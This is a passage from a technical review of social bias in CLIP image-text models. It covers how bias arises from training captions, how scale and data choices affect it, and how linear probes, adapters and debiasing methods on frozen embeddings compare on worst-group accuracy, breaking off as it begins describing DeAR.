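As log ratios, the figures are a skew of about 0.45 for men and about 1.12 for Middle Eastern people. Captions for men were also more often negative in tone than captions for women (33% against 21%), and the rate was highest for Middle Eastern people, at 40%. A caption with a crime word may describe a victim, a lawyer or an actor, so these counts do not measure how often people are described as criminals online. But CLIP's loss depends only on which images and words occur together, so it does not separate these cases either.

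The pattern for men fits OpenAI's FairFace test, where CLIP assigned crime labels to men more often. The pattern for race fits less well, since CLIP assigned crime labels most often to white people in that test, but they are under-represented among LAION's crime captions. OpenAI trained CLIP on different data, and its test results depended heavily on the prompts, so the mismatch is weak evidence either way.

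### How much of the bias co-occurrence explains

With the labels in place, Girrbach and colleagues could compare the data with models trained on it. Their main list had 2,261 words for kinds of people, such as "sailor", "client" and "homeowner", each of which occurs at least 100 times in the captions. For every word they took the images that show only women or only men and calculated the share that show women. They then measured the same word's association with gender in CLIP:

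d(word) = [ mean cosine with images of women − mean cosine with images of men ] / standard deviation

Finally, they fitted a straight line to predict d from the share of women in the data. The fit explained 71% of the variation between words when the test images came from LAION-400M itself, and 57% and 64% when they came from two other datasets. The results were similar across 12 CLIP models. Curved fits explained only one to three percentage points more.

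These figures are the best evidence that CLIP's gender associations come from its captions, but they are only correlational, because the team did not retrain CLIP on altered captions. The percentage also does not measure whether training exaggerates the bias, since a model that doubled every association in its data would still fit a straight line perfectly. Finally, the gender labels come from a model that sometimes relied on clothing when the person was mostly hidden. If it labeled someone a man because of a soldier's uniform, its own stereotype would affect the count for "soldier".

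The results for race were inconclusive because too few of the words occurred often enough with non-white people. The same reasoning makes it plausible that captions contribute to racial bias in CLIP, but there is no comparable measurement of this link.

### Does scale help?

If bias comes from captions, the choice of training data should matter more than the size of the encoder. Ghate, Slaughter and colleagues (2025), in *Intrinsic Bias is Predicted by Pretraining Data and Correlates with Downstream Performance*, tested this on 131 CLIP models, with 26 training datasets and 55 architectures. They used embedding association tests, which adapt a method from psychology. Such a test takes two groups, say images of white and Black people, and two sets of pleasant and unpleasant words or images. For each member w of a group it computes

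s(w) = mean cosine with the pleasant set − mean cosine with the unpleasant set

and then divides the difference between the groups' averages by the standard deviation of s. A positive result matches the association usually found in people.

In a regression on all 3,406 results, only training data was a significant predictor, not architecture, number of parameters or dataset size. The effect was 0.33 larger for models trained on LAION than for those trained on Conceptual 12M, 0.35 larger for OpenAI's data and 0.61 larger for DFN. The makers of Conceptual 12M replaced people's names in the captions with a general "person" token. DFN is a family of datasets in which a neural network selects the image-text pairs that produce accurate models. Ghate and colleagues conclude that filtering for performance tends to increase bias.

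That conclusion needs some caution because the 26 tests include harmless ones. The largest effects came from tests of whether models associate flowers with pleasantness more than insects, and musical instruments more than weapons. A more capable model should score higher on these tests, and the correlations with accuracy were strong, between 0.44 and 0.82. The regression pooled them with the tests on people, so part of DFN's 0.61 may reflect harmless associations rather than demographic bias. When the groups were images and the attributes were words, the arrangement closest to zero-shot classification, the average effects for race and age ran opposite to the human pattern.

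Al Sahili and colleagues compared fewer models but varied the factors more cleanly, using two encoder sizes and three sets of training data. They measured how unevenly each model assigned crime labels to different groups with "Max Skew", the relative gap between two groups' rates. If a model labels 12% of one group and 8% of another as criminal, the value is 0.5. For race, they average over all pairs of groups.

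| Encoder | Training data | Gender, FairFace | Gender, PATA | Race, FairFace | Race, PATA | Images labelled criminal, FairFace |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| ViT-B/32 | OpenAI, 400M | 1.19 | 1.09 | 1.81 | 3.59 | 8% |
| ViT-B/32 | LAION, 400M | 0.45 | 1.86 | 1.64 | 0.69 | 6% |
| ViT-B/32 | LAION, 2B | 1.07 | 1.98 | 1.30 | 1.34 | 5% |
| ViT-L/14 | OpenAI, 400M | 0.23 | 0.20 | 5.28 | 1.54 | 13% |
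| ViT-L/14 | LAION, 400M | 2.18 | 3.10 | 2.76 | 2.18 | 3% |
| ViT-L/14 | LAION, 2B | 2.65 | 1.24 | 4.02 | 4.64 | 3% |

A larger encoder increased the skew in seven of eight comparisons when trained on LAION data, but reduced it in three of four when trained on OpenAI's data. Going from 400 million to 2 billion LAION pairs increased the skew in six of eight comparisons. Replacing OpenAI's data with the same amount of LAION data raised the gender skew in three of four comparisons and lowered the race skew in three of four. The paper's abstract reports the opposite for this last result, with lower gender skew and higher race skew, but the table does not support that.

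Relative gaps can also mislead when a label is rare. On FairFace, the large LAION-400M encoder has a gender skew of 2.18, compared with 0.23 for OpenAI's, but it labels only 3% of people as criminals, while OpenAI's labels 13%. If men and women are equally numerous, the gap between the genders is roughly 3 percentage points for both models. The audit covers too few models (six), and its ratios are too unstable, to rank the three factors with much confidence, but it clearly shows that the same change in size can help with one dataset and hurt with another.

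The largest comparison, *Scaling Vision-Language Models Is Not Enough to Mitigate Bias* (Sarridis, Kompatsiaris and Papadopoulos, 2026), measured the zero-shot worst-group accuracy of 194 public models on two tasks. The first was classifying hair colour in CelebA. The second was classifying the type of car in UrbanCars, where each car is pasted onto a city or country background beside a typical city or country object. UrbanCars contains no demographic groups. The table gives rank correlations across the models, where 1 means the two rankings agree exactly.

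| | ImageNet accuracy | Worst group, CelebA | Worst group, UrbanCars |
|---|---|---|---|
| Number of parameters | 0.68 | 0.48 | 0.05 |
| Amount of training data | 0.59 | 0.57 | 0.41 |

Bigger models are often trained on better data too, so Sarridis and colleagues also made 26 comparisons in which only the encoder's size changed. A larger encoder improved ImageNet accuracy by 2.6 points on average but lowered worst-group accuracy by 0.6 points on CelebA and 4.2 on UrbanCars. The apparent benefit of size on CelebA therefore seems to come from other factors that accompany it, such as better training data.

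The headline result for data quality, a 25-point advantage for the curated DFNDR-2B over the unfiltered CommonCrawl-2.5B, comes from a test on cars. On CelebA the two datasets differ by 0.3 points. Another pair differs widely on CelebA (81.1% for the filtered DataComp-1B and 52.7% for the unfiltered CommonPool-1B), but the models trained on the unfiltered data were also much less accurate on ImageNet (54.0%, against 77.3%). On UrbanCars, DataComp-1B and CommonPool-1B tied at 62.0%.

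### Where the scaling studies agree

All three studies find that using a larger encoder does not reliably reduce bias and that the choice of data has larger or more consistent effects. They disagree about whether more data helps. Ghate and colleagues found no significant effect, Al Sahili and colleagues found that it mostly hurt, and Sarridis and colleagues found that it helped.

Much of the disagreement disappears once associations and error rates are considered separately. *Scaling Pre-training to One Hundred Billion Data for Vision Language Models* (2025) measured both while increasing the training data from 10 billion to 100 billion examples. The larger dataset narrowed the differences in accuracy between groups, but it did not reduce the models' preference for the label "male" over "female" on random ImageNet images, or the associations between gender and occupation. Both results are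 expected if the added data has the same skew as the old. The encoder trains on more examples of rare groups and makes fewer mistakes on them, but it also estimates the skewed associations more accurately.

The same distinction explains how DFN can have the largest bias in one study and the best worst-group accuracy on CelebA in another (86.2%, for the 5-billion-pair version). Filtering training data to make models more accurate strengthens the connection between images and words. This helps models classify visible traits such as hair colour, but it can increase bias when a word like "pleasant" doesn't describe anything visible.

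Training on more data may also teach the encoder associations that appear too rarely in smaller datasets to be learned. *Dataset Scale and Societal Consistency Mediate Facial Impression Bias in Vision-Language AI* tested whether 43 CLIP models reproduce people's first impressions of faces. Only the models trained on the largest dataset reproduced impressions of traits that a face cannot reveal, such as trustworthiness and sexuality. The more widely people shared an impression, the more strongly the models reproduced it.

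### Errors in zero-shot predictions

Occupations are a more practical test than crime labels, because a photograph of someone at work can have a correct answer. *FACET* (2023), which introduced the dataset of the same name, tested zero-shot CLIP with the small ViT-B/32 encoder on photographs of one person each. CLIP recognised nurses and hairdressers better when annotators perceived them as more female. Lian and colleagues measured gender gaps on this dataset and found a maximum more than five times the average, which suggests that many occupations have small gaps and a few have much larger ones.

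If CLIP classifies real photographs of male and female nurses differently, it might be responding to differences in setting or pose rather than to gender. *Leveraging Diffusion Perturbations for Measuring Fairness in Computer Vision* (2023) used an image generator to make sets of pictures for each occupation that vary the person's perceived race. Across the models, accuracy was 6.1% lower for Black people than for white people, and 3.2% lower for both East Asian and Indian people. Two CLIP models, one trained on OpenAI's data and one on LAION-400M, were 10 to 13% less accurate for Black chefs than for white ones, and they more often labeled non-white chefs "line cooks". This design makes setting and pose less likely explanations but doesn't rule them out, because a generator has biases of its own and may draw a Black chef in a plainer kitchen.

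Training data also affected the results on these pictures. A CLIP model trained on LAION-2B was the fairest of three for chefs, and OpenAI's was the fairest for every other occupation tested. Someone who audited only chefs would therefore have picked the wrong encoder for the other occupations.

Harmful labels also appear in zero-shot tests on other images. *The Bias of Harmful Label Associations in Vision-Language Models* (Hazirbas, 2025) reports on more than 70,000 videos from the Casual Conversations datasets, whose participants supplied some of their own demographic labels. Several leading models were four to seven times as likely to give harmful labels to people with darker skin as to people with lighter skin. Larger encoders had the same disparities and were more confident in the harmful predictions.

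### Is the image encoder or the text encoder responsible?

A zero-shot score depends on both encoders. For embeddings of length 1, the gap between a man's image u_m and a woman's image u_w on a text t is

gap = (u_m − u_w) · t

The gap is zero if the two images have the same embedding, or if the text's embedding is at right angles to the difference between the image embeddings. A developer could remove the gap by changing either encoder. But a linear probe doesn't use the text encoder, so correcting that encoder wouldn't change the probe's input.

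In *Freeze and Reveal*, Kavuri, Karanam and colleagues (2025) tried to find out whether the text encoder or the image encoder contributes more to bias. They fine-tuned a small CLIP model (ViT-B/32) on celebrity faces that contradict gender stereotypes, training the text encoder, the image encoder or both. They tested it on VisoGender, a benchmark in which the model must match people in work scenes with the right gender. Its harder half shows two people in different roles.

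| Encoder trained | Gender gap, two people | Average accuracy, two people |
|---|---|---|
| Neither | 0.30 | 0.56 |
| Text | 0.17 | 0.57 |
| Image | 0.08 | 0.58 |
| Both | 0.07 | 0.63 |

Kavuri and colleagues conclude that CLIP's image encoder is more biased than its text encoder. The two encoders ranked the same way on photographs showing only one person, but the gap there was only 0.06 to begin with. A second method, which picks a third of the training images by how stereotypical they are, gave much weaker support for the conclusion, with a gap of 0.29 after training the image encoder and 0.37 after training the text encoder. A third method, which subtracts what a model learns from stereotypical images, ruined the model's accuracy, so the gaps measured with it mean little.

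*Images Speak Louder than Words* (2024) found that correcting the image module reduced gender bias more than correcting the text module in GLIP, a model related to CLIP that detects the objects named in a text. On two datasets, correcting the image module reduced bias by about 22% and 9%, while correcting the text module reduced it by about 8% and 1%.

However, the formula above shows why such experiments can't establish where the bias is. They only identify the encoder in which a particular correction works best. In PaliGemma 2, a model that writes text about images, Kavuri and colleagues found that training the text side helped more, but they note that it has 2.5 billion parameters to the image side's 0.5 billion. A correction may work better on one side simply because that side has more capacity to change. Their training images also showed faces with attributes such as beards, fringes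 and glasses, not people at work, so the image encoder may have improved by getting better at recognising gender. A developer with a frozen image encoder can more safely conclude that text corrections alone leave a substantial part of the gap.

### What "inherited" means

There is evidence that a more biased encoder makes the zero-shot systems built on it more biased. Ghate, Charlesworth and colleagues (2025) found that biases in the embeddings of CLIP-like models carry over systematically into zero-shot retrieval. This is almost true by construction, because a zero-shot system has no information other than the image and text embeddings.

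The evidence that encoder bias carries over is much weaker for systems with further training. In *From Global to Local*, Ramos, Hirota and colleagues took ten CLIP encoders with similar general accuracy but different levels of bias. They connected each frozen encoder to a frozen language model through a small trained network that converts image embeddings into input for the language model. The resulting systems answered questions about images and wrote captions. None of the 28 rank correlations between measures of bias in the encoder and in the finished system was statistically significant, and the strongest was 0.61.

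They attribute this to training, which makes the systems converge. The average similarity between the encoders' embedding spaces was 0.940 before training and 0.994 after the connecting network had adapted each encoder to the same language model. The variation between pairs also shrank by a factor of more than five. If the language model receives nearly the same inputs whatever the encoder, the remaining differences in bias may be little more than noise.

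However, the study had little chance of detecting a moderate relationship, because with ten encoders a rank correlation must reach about 0.65 to be significant at the 5% level. The ten also came from a set of 29 models all trained on subsets of LAION, so the source of the data, which was the best predictor of bias among the 131 models, hardly varied.

Finished systems can also inherit bias from their encoders without inheriting the encoders' ranking from least to most biased. Suppose all ten encoders associate "nurse" with women to about the same degree, and all ten finished systems do too. The correlation across encoders could be zero even though every system got the association from its encoder. Ramos and colleagues found only that an encoder's low bias score is a poor guide to which finished system will be fairer.

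The bias score also depends on the images used to measure it. When the team grouped photographs of people by content, the encoder with the fourth-lowest gender bias overall had the highest on images with guitars. Across all 29 encoders, rankings on the full set agreed reasonably well with rankings on watermarked photographs (a correlation of 0.59 for gender), but not with rankings on sports, music or walking scenes. A developer who picks an encoder by its overall score may therefore get one that is more biased than the alternatives on the images they use.

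A zero-shot classifier inherits CLIP's bias directly, because the associations between the image and prompt embeddings decide the label. A linear probe inherits it less directly. The frozen embedding encodes gender, race and age alongside the features the probe needs, and the labelled training images determine how much weight the probe gives these attributes. If most of the blond people in those images are women, a probe trained to detect blond hair can learn to use gender as a clue, even when the zero-shot classifier did not.

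## Linear probes and adapters compared on the worst-served group

About 94% of the blond people in CelebA's training set are women. Zhang and Ré measured how much this imbalance affects classifiers built on frozen CLIP embeddings. They trained several classifiers to label celebrities as blond or not blond, and calculated worst-group accuracy over four groups: blond women, blond men, non-blond women and non-blond men. The table gives percentages, averaged over three training runs.

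| Classifier | ResNet-50, worst group | ResNet-50, average | ViT-L/14, worst group | ViT-L/14, average |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Zero-shot | 74.0 | 81.9 | 62.1 | 71.9 |
| Linear probe | 11.9 | 94.7 | 28.3 | 94.7 |
| Plain adapter | 36.1 | 94.2 | 36.7 | 94.2 |
| Contrastive adapter | 90.0 | 90.7 | 84.6 | 90.4 |

The plain and contrastive adapters have the same architecture and differ only in how Zhang and Ré trained them. Ordinary training made CLIP more accurate on average but far less accurate for the worst-served group. With ResNet-50, the linear probe gained 12.8 points on average but lost 62.1 on the worst group, where the plain adapter lost 37.9. Only the contrastive adapter beat zero-shot classification on both average and worst-group accuracy, and it did so with both encoders.

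### How little the average loses

The sizes of the groups explain how a classifier can fail one of them and still score almost 95%.

| Group | Training images | Test images |
|---|---|---|
| Blond women | 22,880 | 2,480 |
| Blond men | 1,387 | 180 |
| Other women | 71,629 | 9,767 |
| Other men | 66,874 | 7,535 |
| All | 162,770 | 19,962 |

Most of these counts come from *Project-Probe-Aggregate* (Zhu, Cui and colleagues, 2025), which also gives 9,767 as the number of non-blond men in the test set. That looks like the corresponding figure for women, printed by mistake. The counts in *Bias Redistribution in Visual Machine Unlearning* (2026) add up to 7,715 men in the same test set, and subtracting the 180 blond men leaves 7,535.

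Zhang and Ré do not say which group had an accuracy of 11.9% with the ResNet-50 probe, but it must be the blond men. The same accuracy in any larger group would have pulled the average below 90%. The probe therefore missed about 159 of the 180 blond men:

159 / 19,962 ≈ 0.8%

Those mistakes lowered average accuracy by 0.8 points, and missing every blond man would have lowered it by 0.9. A developer who compares averages will hardly notice the difference.

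The average is also misleading because a classifier that labelled everyone "not blond" would be right 86.7% of the time, compared with 81.9% for the zero-shot classifier. Most of CLIP's zero-shot mistakes are on people who aren't blond, whom it labels as blond. An average of 81.9% means about 3,600 mistakes. Since no group's accuracy fell below 74%, at most 692 of those mistakes were on blond people, which leaves at least 2,900 on people who weren't.

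The contrastive adapter recognised at least 140 more blond men than the probe, but its average accuracy is 4 points lower, which is about 800 fewer correct labels in total. For each additional blond man it got right, it made six or seven additional mistakes on other people. Whether that is worthwhile depends on the use. Worst-group accuracy ignores group size, so it rises sharply despite the additional mistakes.

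### Why ordinary training widens the gap

Ordinary training minimises the average loss over all training images, so a group influences the result in proportion to its size. In CelebA's training set, 24% of the women and 2% of the men are blond. CLIP's embeddings clearly encode gender, so a classifier can lower its loss by requiring stronger evidence of blond hair to label a man blond than to label a woman blond.

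Bayes' rule shows how much stronger. Suppose the hair in a photograph looks like hair that is L times as common among blond people as among others. Then

odds of blond = L × (number of blond people of that gender) / (number of others of that gender)

For a woman, the odds of being blond are the likelihood ratio L × 22,880 / 71,629, so "blond" is the more likely label when L exceeds 3.1. For a man, the odds are L × 1,387 / 66,874, and L must exceed 48. With L = 10, a woman has a 76% chance of being blond and a man a 17% chance, although their hair looks the same. The calculation assumes that gender is always visible and that blond hair looks alike on men and women. A real probe only approximates this calculation.

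Because the test set has nearly the same mix of groups as the training set, this rule is close to the best one for average accuracy. The training objective should therefore produce the gap, and longer training or a better optimiser probably would not remove it. Zhang and Ré also tried a method with no training, which gives each test image the label of the most similar training image. Its accuracy was 91.1% on average but 19.4% on the worst group, so imbalanced examples are enough to produce the gap.

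Ordinary training helps the worst-served group when the groups are balanced, as in Living-17, a set of animal photographs in which each class contains several species in nearly equal numbers. With ResNet-50 embeddings, the linear probe raised worst-group accuracy from 6.0% to 53.3%, the plain adapter raised it to 70.7%, and the contrastive adapter raised it to only 62.0%.

How much a classifier relies on a shortcut depends on how easily it can extract the correct class from the embedding, as well as on group imbalance. The training set of Waterbirds, a dataset of birds pasted onto land or water backgrounds, has 1,057 waterbirds on water but only 56 on land. With ResNet-50, the probe lowered worst-group accuracy from 36.6% to 7.9%, but the plain adapter raised it to 60.8%. With ViT-L/14, even the probe raised it, from 25.7% to 65.9%.

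### Contrastive adapting, step by step

Zhang and Ré explain the gap in terms of distances between embeddings. They found that worst-group accuracy was higher when images of the same class but different groups had more similar embeddings. The ordinary loss draws each image towards the prompt for its class, but it does not directly draw images towards one another. Contrastive adapting adds this:

1. Predict the class of every training image without training on its label.
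2. Choose an anchor, an image for which this initial prediction is wrong. It might be a blond man predicted to be "not blond".
3. Sample 2,048 positives, which are images of the anchor's class with correct initial predictions. For the blond man, these would probably be mostly blond women.
4. Find the 4,096 images in the other class whose embeddings are most similar to the anchor's, and sample 2,048 of them as hard negatives. These would probably include many men who are not blond.
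5. Update the adapter to bring the anchor closer to the positives than to the negatives.
6. Update it again with the ordinary loss, on data in which the wrongly predicted images of each class repeat until they are as numerous as the correctly predicted ones.

Let a, p and m be the adapted embeddings of the anchor, a positive and a negative, each scaled to length 1. The loss in step 5 is the average over the positives of

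−log [ exp(a · p / τ) / ( exp(a · p / τ) + Σ_m exp(a · m / τ) ) ]

with τ = 0.1. Take one positive and one negative. If the anchor has a cosine of 0.5 with the positive and 0.7 with the negative, the fraction is 0.12 and the loss is 2.13. If training changes the cosines to 0.8 and 0.3, the loss falls to 0.007.

On CelebA, Zhang and Ré got the initial predictions by sorting the embeddings into two clusters instead of from zero-shot CLIP, the intended source. They had tried both, and clustering gave better worst-group accuracy on the validation images. They don't report what the images in each cluster had in common. If one cluster contained mostly women and the other mostly men, the "wrong" predictions would be mainly blond men and women who aren't blond, and the method would have found the gender groups without gender labels. That would help explain why it works so well on this dataset.

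Zhang and Ré tested the method's parts separately only on Waterbirds. With ResNet-50, worst-group accuracy was 83.7% with both losses, 60.7% without the ordinary loss and 56.3% without the contrastive loss. The plain adapter reached 60.8%, so repeating the wrongly predicted images did not help on its own in this test.

On CelebA, the contrastive adapter's 90.0% was about equal to the best earlier result from retraining a whole ResNet-50, which was 89.8%.

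### Does the adapter make the difference?

The first table compares an adapter with special training to a linear probe without it, so we can't tell from it whether the adapter or the training caused the improvement. Zhang and Ré also tested two improved versions of the linear probe, which allow a fairer comparison.

Deep feature reweighting (DFR) trains an ordinary linear probe on data with balanced groups. Zhang and Ré did not use gender labels for the training images, so they split each class by whether the initial prediction was correct. They then balanced these groups by either repeating images from the smaller ones or discarding images from the larger ones.

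The other is WiSE-FT, which mixes the probe with the zero-shot classifier:

score of class c = (α · w_c + (1 − α) · t_c) · u

Here w_c holds the probe's weights, t_c is the prompt embedding and u is the image embedding. The result is still a linear classifier.

| Classifier | ResNet-50, worst group | ResNet-50, average | ViT-L/14, worst group | ViT-L/14, average |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Probe, images repeated | 89.6 | 91.8 | 83.7 | 91.2 |
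| Probe, images discarded | 76.9 | 92.5 | 76.3 | 92.1 |
| Probe mixed with zero-shot | 85.6 | 88.6 | 80.0 | 87.4 |
| Contrastive adapter | 90.0 | 90.7 | 84.6 | 90.4 |

The probe trained on repeated images does nearly as well as the contrastive adapter on the worst group. If that group is still the blond men, the differences of 0.4 and 0.9 points amount to one or two people out of 180. At 90% accuracy, the margin of error for a group of that size is about 4 points either way. The probe has the higher average accuracy with both encoders, by 1.1 and 0.8 points.

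This result weakens the explanation based on distances. A linear probe does not change the embeddings, so the blond men stayed as far from the blond women as before, yet the probe still recognised most of the men as blond. The frozen embeddings already contained enough information about hair colour, but ordinary training had given hair colour and gender the wrong relative weights for this task.

Mixing is simpler still, since it adds only one number, α, to an already trained probe. With ResNet-50, the mixture reaches 85.6% worst-group accuracy, compared with 74.0% for the zero-shot classifier and 11.9% for the probe. It can improve on both because the zero-shot classifier labels too many people blond, while the probe labels too few men blond. However, the mixture has the lowest average accuracy in the table.

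Changing only the prompts was less reliable. When Zhang and Ré wrote prompts that named the gender as well as the hair colour, worst-group accuracy rose from 62.1% to 72.4% with ViT-L/14 but fell from 74.0% to 70.8% with ResNet-50.

The case for the contrastive adapter is much stronger on Waterbirds. Its worst-group accuracy was 83.7% with ResNet-50 and 86.9% with ViT-L/14, compared with 63.9% and 65.9% for the best rebalanced probes. Despite these results, later work with a better way of finding the groups suggests that an adapter is not necessary.

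### Choosing a model still takes gender labels

Contrastive adapting needs no gender labels for the training images, but Zhang and Ré used gender labels for the validation images. They used worst-group accuracy on the validation set to choose the settings, when to stop training, and whether to use prompts or clustering. A developer with no gender labels could not repeat this procedure.

The same rule applied to the ordinary probe and the plain adapter, so their poor results don't come from choosing models by average accuracy. No setting that Zhang and Ré tried made ordinary training fair to blond men.

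The validation set also has few examples from the worst-served group. According to *HSFM* (2026), it contains 182 blond men, so each one changes the group's accuracy by more than half a percentage point. Comparing many settings on so few people will sometimes favour one that did well by chance. *HSFM* also includes a harder version of the task, with only 100 blond men in the training set and 100 test images per group, so each test image changes its group's accuracy by a full percentage point.

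CLIP could supply the missing labels, since it predicts perceived gender well. Dehdashtian, Wang and Boddeti (2024) do this for unlabeled training images in *FairerCLIP*, but they still assume that the validation images have gender labels.

### The same training for probes, prompts and adapters

Zhu and colleagues give the clearest test of whether the adapter matters, because they applied the same correction to several kinds of classifier. Their method, Project-Probe-Aggregate, has three steps.

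The first step trains a classifier that is biased on purpose. Zhu and colleagues use projection to remove the directions of the class prompts from each image embedding. If the rows of Z are the prompt embeddings, they multiply the image embedding by

Π = I − Zᵀ(ZZᵀ)⁻¹Z

This step projects out hair colour, whereas corrections for bias usually project out gender. A classifier trained on what remains has to rely more on gender, so it tends to misclassify people who don't fit the usual link between gender and hair colour, such as blond men.

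The second step divides each class into images the biased classifier got right and images it got wrong, which gives four groups. A new linear probe then learns to predict the group. The method adds ln(share of the training set) to each group's score during training, so the weights don't have to account for how common the group is, and omits this term at test time. With the true gender groups, the difference in this term between blond men and other men would be ln(1,387 / 66,874), or −3.88. This difference is why L had to exceed 48 in the earlier calculation, since e^3.88 is about 48.

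The third step adds the weights of the two groups in each class, which leaves an ordinary linear classifier for blond and not blond. With ResNet-50, the method trains 4,096 parameters, compared with 263,424 for the contrastive adapter.

The next table compares ordinary training with this method on CelebA. Each cell gives worst-group accuracy, then average accuracy. "Learned prompts" means training adjusts the prompts' word embeddings and leaves the image embeddings unchanged.

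| Classifier | ResNet-50, ordinary | ResNet-50, corrected | ViT-L/14, ordinary | ViT-L/14, corrected |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Linear probe | 11.9 / 94.7 | 91.1 / 92.1 | 28.3 / 94.7 | 90.4 / 91.0 |
| Adapter | 60.6 / 94.4 | 91.5 / 92.5 | 54.4 / 94.5 | 88.3 / 91.7 |
| Learned prompts | 35.0 / 94.8 | 90.0 / 92.2 | 26.7 / 94.6 | 85.6 / 88.3 |

The correction raised worst-group accuracy by at least 30 points for every classifier. After correction, the choice of classifier changed the result by 1.5 points with ResNet-50, where the adapter was slightly ahead, and by 4.8 points with ViT-L/14, where the linear probe was slightly ahead. On Waterbirds, the corrected probe reached 84.3% with ResNet-50 and 87.2% with ViT-L/14, a little above the contrastive adapter in both cases. A linear probe can therefore do as well as an adapter even where simple rebalancing failed.

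Finding the right groups accounts for much of the gain. With ResNet-50 on CelebA, the method reached 91.1% using inferred groups and 91.5% using true gender labels. It reached 70.0% when Zhu and colleagues skipped the projection, and 29.4% when they kept the projection but left out the adjustment for group size. They also checked the inferred groups directly on Waterbirds, where the biased classifier's mistakes included 80.4% of the images in the worst group, compared with 46.4% for the approach used in contrastive adapting.

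Zhu and colleagues also present a proof that their classifier minimises the average of the groups' error rates. One step replaces a sum of probability ratios with a sum of their logarithms, and the two sums can favour different classes. The proof therefore holds only in special cases, such as when the evidence about hair and the evidence about gender are independent, but the measured accuracies don't depend on the proof.

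Some baselines differ considerably between the two papers. Zhu and colleagues report a zero-shot worst-group accuracy of 55.0% with ResNet-50 and 27.0% with ViT-L/14, while Zhang and Ré report 74.0% and 62.1%. Different prompts probably account for most of this gap, since Zhang and Ré chose theirs to do well on the worst group. The plain adapter scored 60.6% in one paper and 36.1% in the other. Zhu and colleagues' version also adapts the text embeddings and starts from the zero-shot classifier. The uncorrected probe's results are identical to the decimal, which suggests that Zhu and colleagues reused the earlier figures rather than replicating them independently.

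Results for rebalanced probes also vary between papers. With ResNet-50 and true gender labels for the training images, Zhu and colleagues report 80.0% for DFR, almost 10 points less than Zhang and Ré got with inferred groups. Differences of a few points between methods from separate papers therefore mean little. Correcting the training improves results by much more than that in both papers.

Zhu and colleagues also retrained the whole ResNet-50 encoder with their method. The retrained encoder reached 91.8% on the worst group and 93.2% on average, compared with 91.1% and 92.1% for the probe. On this task, keeping the encoder frozen lowered accuracy by about one point.

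### Harder tasks and other encoders

Hair colour may be an unusually easy case. Dehdashtian and colleagues distinguish spurious correlations, where the class and gender are related only in the dataset, from intrinsic dependence, where they are related in reality. They put hair colour in the first category and high cheekbones in the second. In their experiments, earlier methods reduced the bias from spurious correlations but were less effective against intrinsic dependence. For cheekbones, gender is real evidence about the class, so stopping a classifier from using it is more likely to reduce accuracy.

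The closest recent comparison of classifiers on one frozen encoder is a medical study, *Subgroup performance analysis of adaptation strategies for chest X-ray foundation models* (Gupta, Stanley and colleagues, 2026). It used Rad-DINO, an encoder trained on chest X-rays without CLIP's pairing of images and texts. The study compared linear classifiers on the encoder's output, a small network similar to an adapter, and a much larger network that combines features from several layers. All three predicted eight findings, such as pneumonia, and the study measured gaps in their performance by race, sex and the angle of the X-ray.

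On all eight findings, the larger network had the highest AUROC, followed by the small network and then the linear classifiers. Neither network consistently narrowed the gaps between racial groups or between the sexes. Race was harder to predict from the small network's output (AUROC 0.77 to 0.83) than from the original embeddings (0.88 to 0.89), but easier to predict from the larger network's (about 0.94). When Gupta and colleagues varied which layers the larger network combined, race was hardest to predict from the early layers, yet those layers had some of the largest performance gaps.

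These results support testing each task separately, but they can't settle the comparison for CLIP. Gupta and colleagues balanced their test groups and measured only AUROC, which can miss the failure found on CelebA. If a classifier lowers every man's "blond" score by the same amount, the men's ranking and AUROC stay the same, but the classifier recognises fewer blond men at a fixed threshold.

Other recent studies differ from the CelebA comparison in what they train or measure. Shkabrii, Beer and colleagues (2026), in *FairSplit*, train a classifier on only some dimensions of the embedding and aim mainly for demographic parity. They report five fairness measures but not worst-group accuracy. *AdFair-CLIP* (2025) retrains CLIP on chest X-rays instead of freezing it. The study found that further training on a task made every method less fair. FairCLIP, an earlier method, improved racial fairness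 over ordinary CLIP by 34% in zero-shot use but by only 14% after transfer to a new task.

### Adversarial training on CLIP embeddings

The methods tested on CelebA change the weight given to each training image. Adversarial training instead directly penalises a classifier for using gender. A second classifier, the adversary, tries to guess gender from the first classifier's output, and the first learns to do its task while making that guess harder.

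In *Mitigating Bias in Concept Bottleneck Models for Fair and Interpretable Image Classification*, Tong, Salaun and colleagues (2026) tested this on frozen embeddings from CLIP's ViT-B/16 encoder. The task was to recognise which of 200 activities a person was doing in 20,792 photographs from the ImSitu dataset. They measured bias amplification, or how much more accurately one can guess gender from a classifier's predictions than from the true labels. To make the comparison fair, they first added random errors to the true labels until the labels were as inaccurate as the predictions.

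| Classifier | Accuracy | Bias amplification |
|---|---|---|
| Zero-shot | 30.74% | 7.12% |
| Trained on embeddings | 44.10% | 8.68% |
| Trained with an adversary | 42.83% | 7.21% |

Ordinary training again improved accuracy and increased bias, though much less than on CelebA. The adversary reduced bias to about the zero-shot level and kept roughly 90% of the gain in accuracy. Tong and colleagues don't report accuracy for each gender and activity, so the classifier might still perform badly on some small group.

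Tong and colleagues repeated the experiment with two concept bottleneck models. These use CLIP to score how well an image matches each of many short phrases, such as "a kitchen", and then classify the image from the scores alone. They report that adversarial training reduced accuracy by 0.7 to 1.3 points across the three models, but the losses calculated from their table are 0.7, 1.3 and 1.5 points. Bias amplification fell by 1.3 to 1.6 points.

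Adversarial training was less dependable with a vision transformer trained on ImageNet. In *Fairness-Aware Low-Rank Adaptation Under Demographic Privacy Constraints*, Kamalaruban, Burrell and colleagues (2025) trained small additions to the model's weight matrices. On CelebA and UTKFace, adversarial training narrowed some gaps in some tasks. Bias fell more consistently with a penalty designed to keep the additions for the task separate from those for predicting gender. Subtracting what the model had learned about gender, and then training it on the task, gave no clear benefit.

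Tong and colleagues also tried deleting the phrases most associated with gender, such as "a necktie" and "a blouse". Retraining the classifier without those phrases made it no fairer, and they suspect that it used the same information from the scores of the remaining phrases. Keeping the old classifier and setting the deleted phrases' scores to zero reduced bias amplification by at most 0.5 points and lowered accuracy by about 0.6 points.

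## Adapters trained to remove gender, race and age from embeddings

Each adapter trained on CelebA corrects one classifier for one task. A photo service that runs fifty classifiers on the same stored embeddings would need fifty adapters, each trained on images labelled with that classifier's classes. An adapter can instead be trained to remove information about gender, race or age from the embeddings themselves, so that every later task starts from corrected embeddings. This training usually requires images with demographic labels, but no labels for the later tasks.

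If the adapter works, both skew and attribute leakage should fall. Most published results are about skew.

### How DeAR trains its correction

DeAR, the method of Seth and colleagues, consists of a single matrix R. The adapter multiplies an image embedding u by R and subtracts the result:

u′ = u − R · u

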